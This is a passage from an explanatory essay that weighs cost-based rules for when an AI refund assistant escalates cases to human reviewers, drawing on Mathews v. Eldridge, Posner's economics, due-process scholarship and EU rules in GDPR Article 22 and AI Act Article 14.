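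The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* is similar. The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. In the refund case, these correspond to the $60, the gain in accuracy from a review, and the $10. Eldridge had lost his benefits after officials considered a questionnaire and medical reports. The Court held that he had no right to a hearing before the benefits stopped. It reasoned that written medical evidence settles most such cases, that a hearing would therefore add little accuracy, and that he would get back pay if he won later. It also noted that money spent protecting people who are probably not entitled to benefits may leave less for those who are.

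The Court put no figures on the three factors, and it wrote that financial cost alone is not "a controlling weight". The test also binds only governments. A private business, such as a shoe shop, has no constitutional duty to give anyone a hearing.

Justice Brennan's dissent shows how an average loss can hide severe individual ones. The majority thought that losing disability benefits temporarily would generally do less harm than losing welfare, which goes to people with nothing else to live on. Brennan pointed to indications that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were sleeping in one bed. A final decision after a hearing took more than a year, and back pay would not undo the harm suffered during the wait.

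### What a price leaves out

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, published the same year as the judgment, Mashaw argued that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values due process is meant to protect. One such value is being heard, whether or not it changes the result. He later wrote about due process in terms of dignity. *Giving Substance to Process* describes a related idea, that a decision is arbitrary by definition if the people it affects had no chance to take part.

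The cost model has no term for being heard. If a reviewer were no more accurate than the assistant about the bereavement, escalation would have a net value of −$10, however much the customer wanted a person to hear about her father. A defender of pricing could add such a term and escalate whenever it exceeded $10. But the customer could then lose her chance to be heard on a day when a long queue raised the price to $40, and people who speak of a right usually mean something that doesn't depend on the length of the queue.

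Her willingness to pay is a poor measure of that term because it depends on how much money she has. A customer who badly needs the $60 may be able to offer less for a hearing than one who would hardly miss the money.

Prices can also concentrate the harm on particular people. Suppose the reviewer needs 12 minutes instead of six for messages from customers who write in a second language. Labour then costs $16 and the whole review $18, which is what the review saves in a contested case. At 13 minutes, a review would cost more than it saves, so under the model the assistant would guess in these customers' cases and keep the reviews for fluent writers. This would lower the total cost, but many people would call it discrimination.

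Attending a hearing can also cost the person concerned a day's wages, in which case the hearing protects their dignity less than it seems to. *Adaptable Due Process* points out that after the US welfare reform of 1996, more recipients had jobs, and many had to choose between giving up a hearing and risking their job to attend it.

### Whose costs the operator counts

Posner's sum includes everyone's time. The retailer's accounts include its reviewers' wages, but not the time customers spend answering questions or waiting. A question with a 2% chance of making a review unnecessary would save the retailer an average of 16 cents in labour, so the retailer would find it worth asking even though it would take $1 worth of the customer's time.

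The retailer also bears the full loss from a wrong refund but only part of the loss from a wrong refusal. Posner argues that companies whose accidents injure strangers buy too little safety equipment, because they weigh the harm only in proportion to their chance of having to pay for it. Suppose one in five wrongly refused customers makes the retailer bear the $60 loss, by winning a complaint or shopping elsewhere. A wrong refusal then costs the retailer $12 on average, while a wrong refund still costs it $60. An assistant that minimised the retailer's losses would refuse any customer whose chance of being owed a refund was below 83%. If it counted both losses in full, that threshold would fall to 50%.

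By the same arithmetic, a review would cost the retailer more than it saves. Correcting a wrong refusal is worth only $12 to the retailer, so increasing accuracy by 30 percentage points would save it $3.60 per review on average, less than the $8 cost of the reviewer's labour.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer for a loss of this kind, but few people will go to a tribunal over a pair of boots. A retailer that wants to count everyone's costs could charge them to the team that runs the assistant, at $1 per question and 80 cents per hour of waiting. The team would then have a reason to cut questions that save only 16 cents. But the retailer would still set these prices, and it would have an interest in keeping them low.

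### Hard limits with prices inside them

One compromise is to set requirements that no saving can override, then minimise cost among the options that meet them. Redish and Marshall (1986) propose this for the law in *Adjudicatory Independence and the Values of Procedural Due Process*. They accept that procedures should vary with the situation, but only above a "value-oriented floor", the core of which is an independent decision maker. For the retailer, that would rule out a reviewer whose bonus depends on how many refunds she refuses.

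The retailer might also require that any refused customer can reach a person, that the language of a message never affects its chance of review, and that the assistant states only rules it can cite. It would then use the formulas to decide how many questions to ask and which other cases to escalate.

The model can still estimate what a limit of this kind costs. Suppose the assistant refuses 300 customers a month on its own, and 60 of them ask for a person. Ten of those 60 refusals were wrong. Reviewing all 60 costs $600. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time corrects 9.5 of the mistakes, worth $570, and wrongly overturns 2.5 good refusals, which costs $150. The guarantee therefore loses $180 a month, or 60 cents per refused customer. Based on the cost model alone, the retailer should abolish the guarantee, but if it treats the guarantee as a hard limit, it accepts that known loss.

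Limits draw on the same reviewers' time. If guaranteed reviews took up all of it, contested cases that nobody had appealed would get none. Somebody therefore has to decide how many reviews the retailer can guarantee, and that decision again requires prices.

### What European law requires

The law sets some limits for the retailer. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or the needs of a contract. Under those two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Refusing someone a loan is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but refusing to refund a pair of boots may not be.

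Where the ban applies, the assistant can't decide alone, regardless of its confidence level or the length of the queue. Where a contract or consent lifts the ban, the law requires something closer to the guarantee in the last example, which is access to a person on request. Having a reviewer sign refusals without reading them probably doesn't avoid the ban, because the software still makes the decision in practice.

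The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The Council of the European Union responded with a negotiating draft dated 20 February, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, says in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council text appears to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure. The existing article applies until an amendment takes effect.

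Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the systems. It doesn't generally require a human to approve every decision. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not ordinary shop refunds.

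These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

In the cost model, Article 14 affects the quality of reviews more than their number. An agency that used AI to decide benefit claims would find it hard to comply if its screen showed reviewers only "Refuse" and a button to approve that decision, even if a human clicked the button every time.
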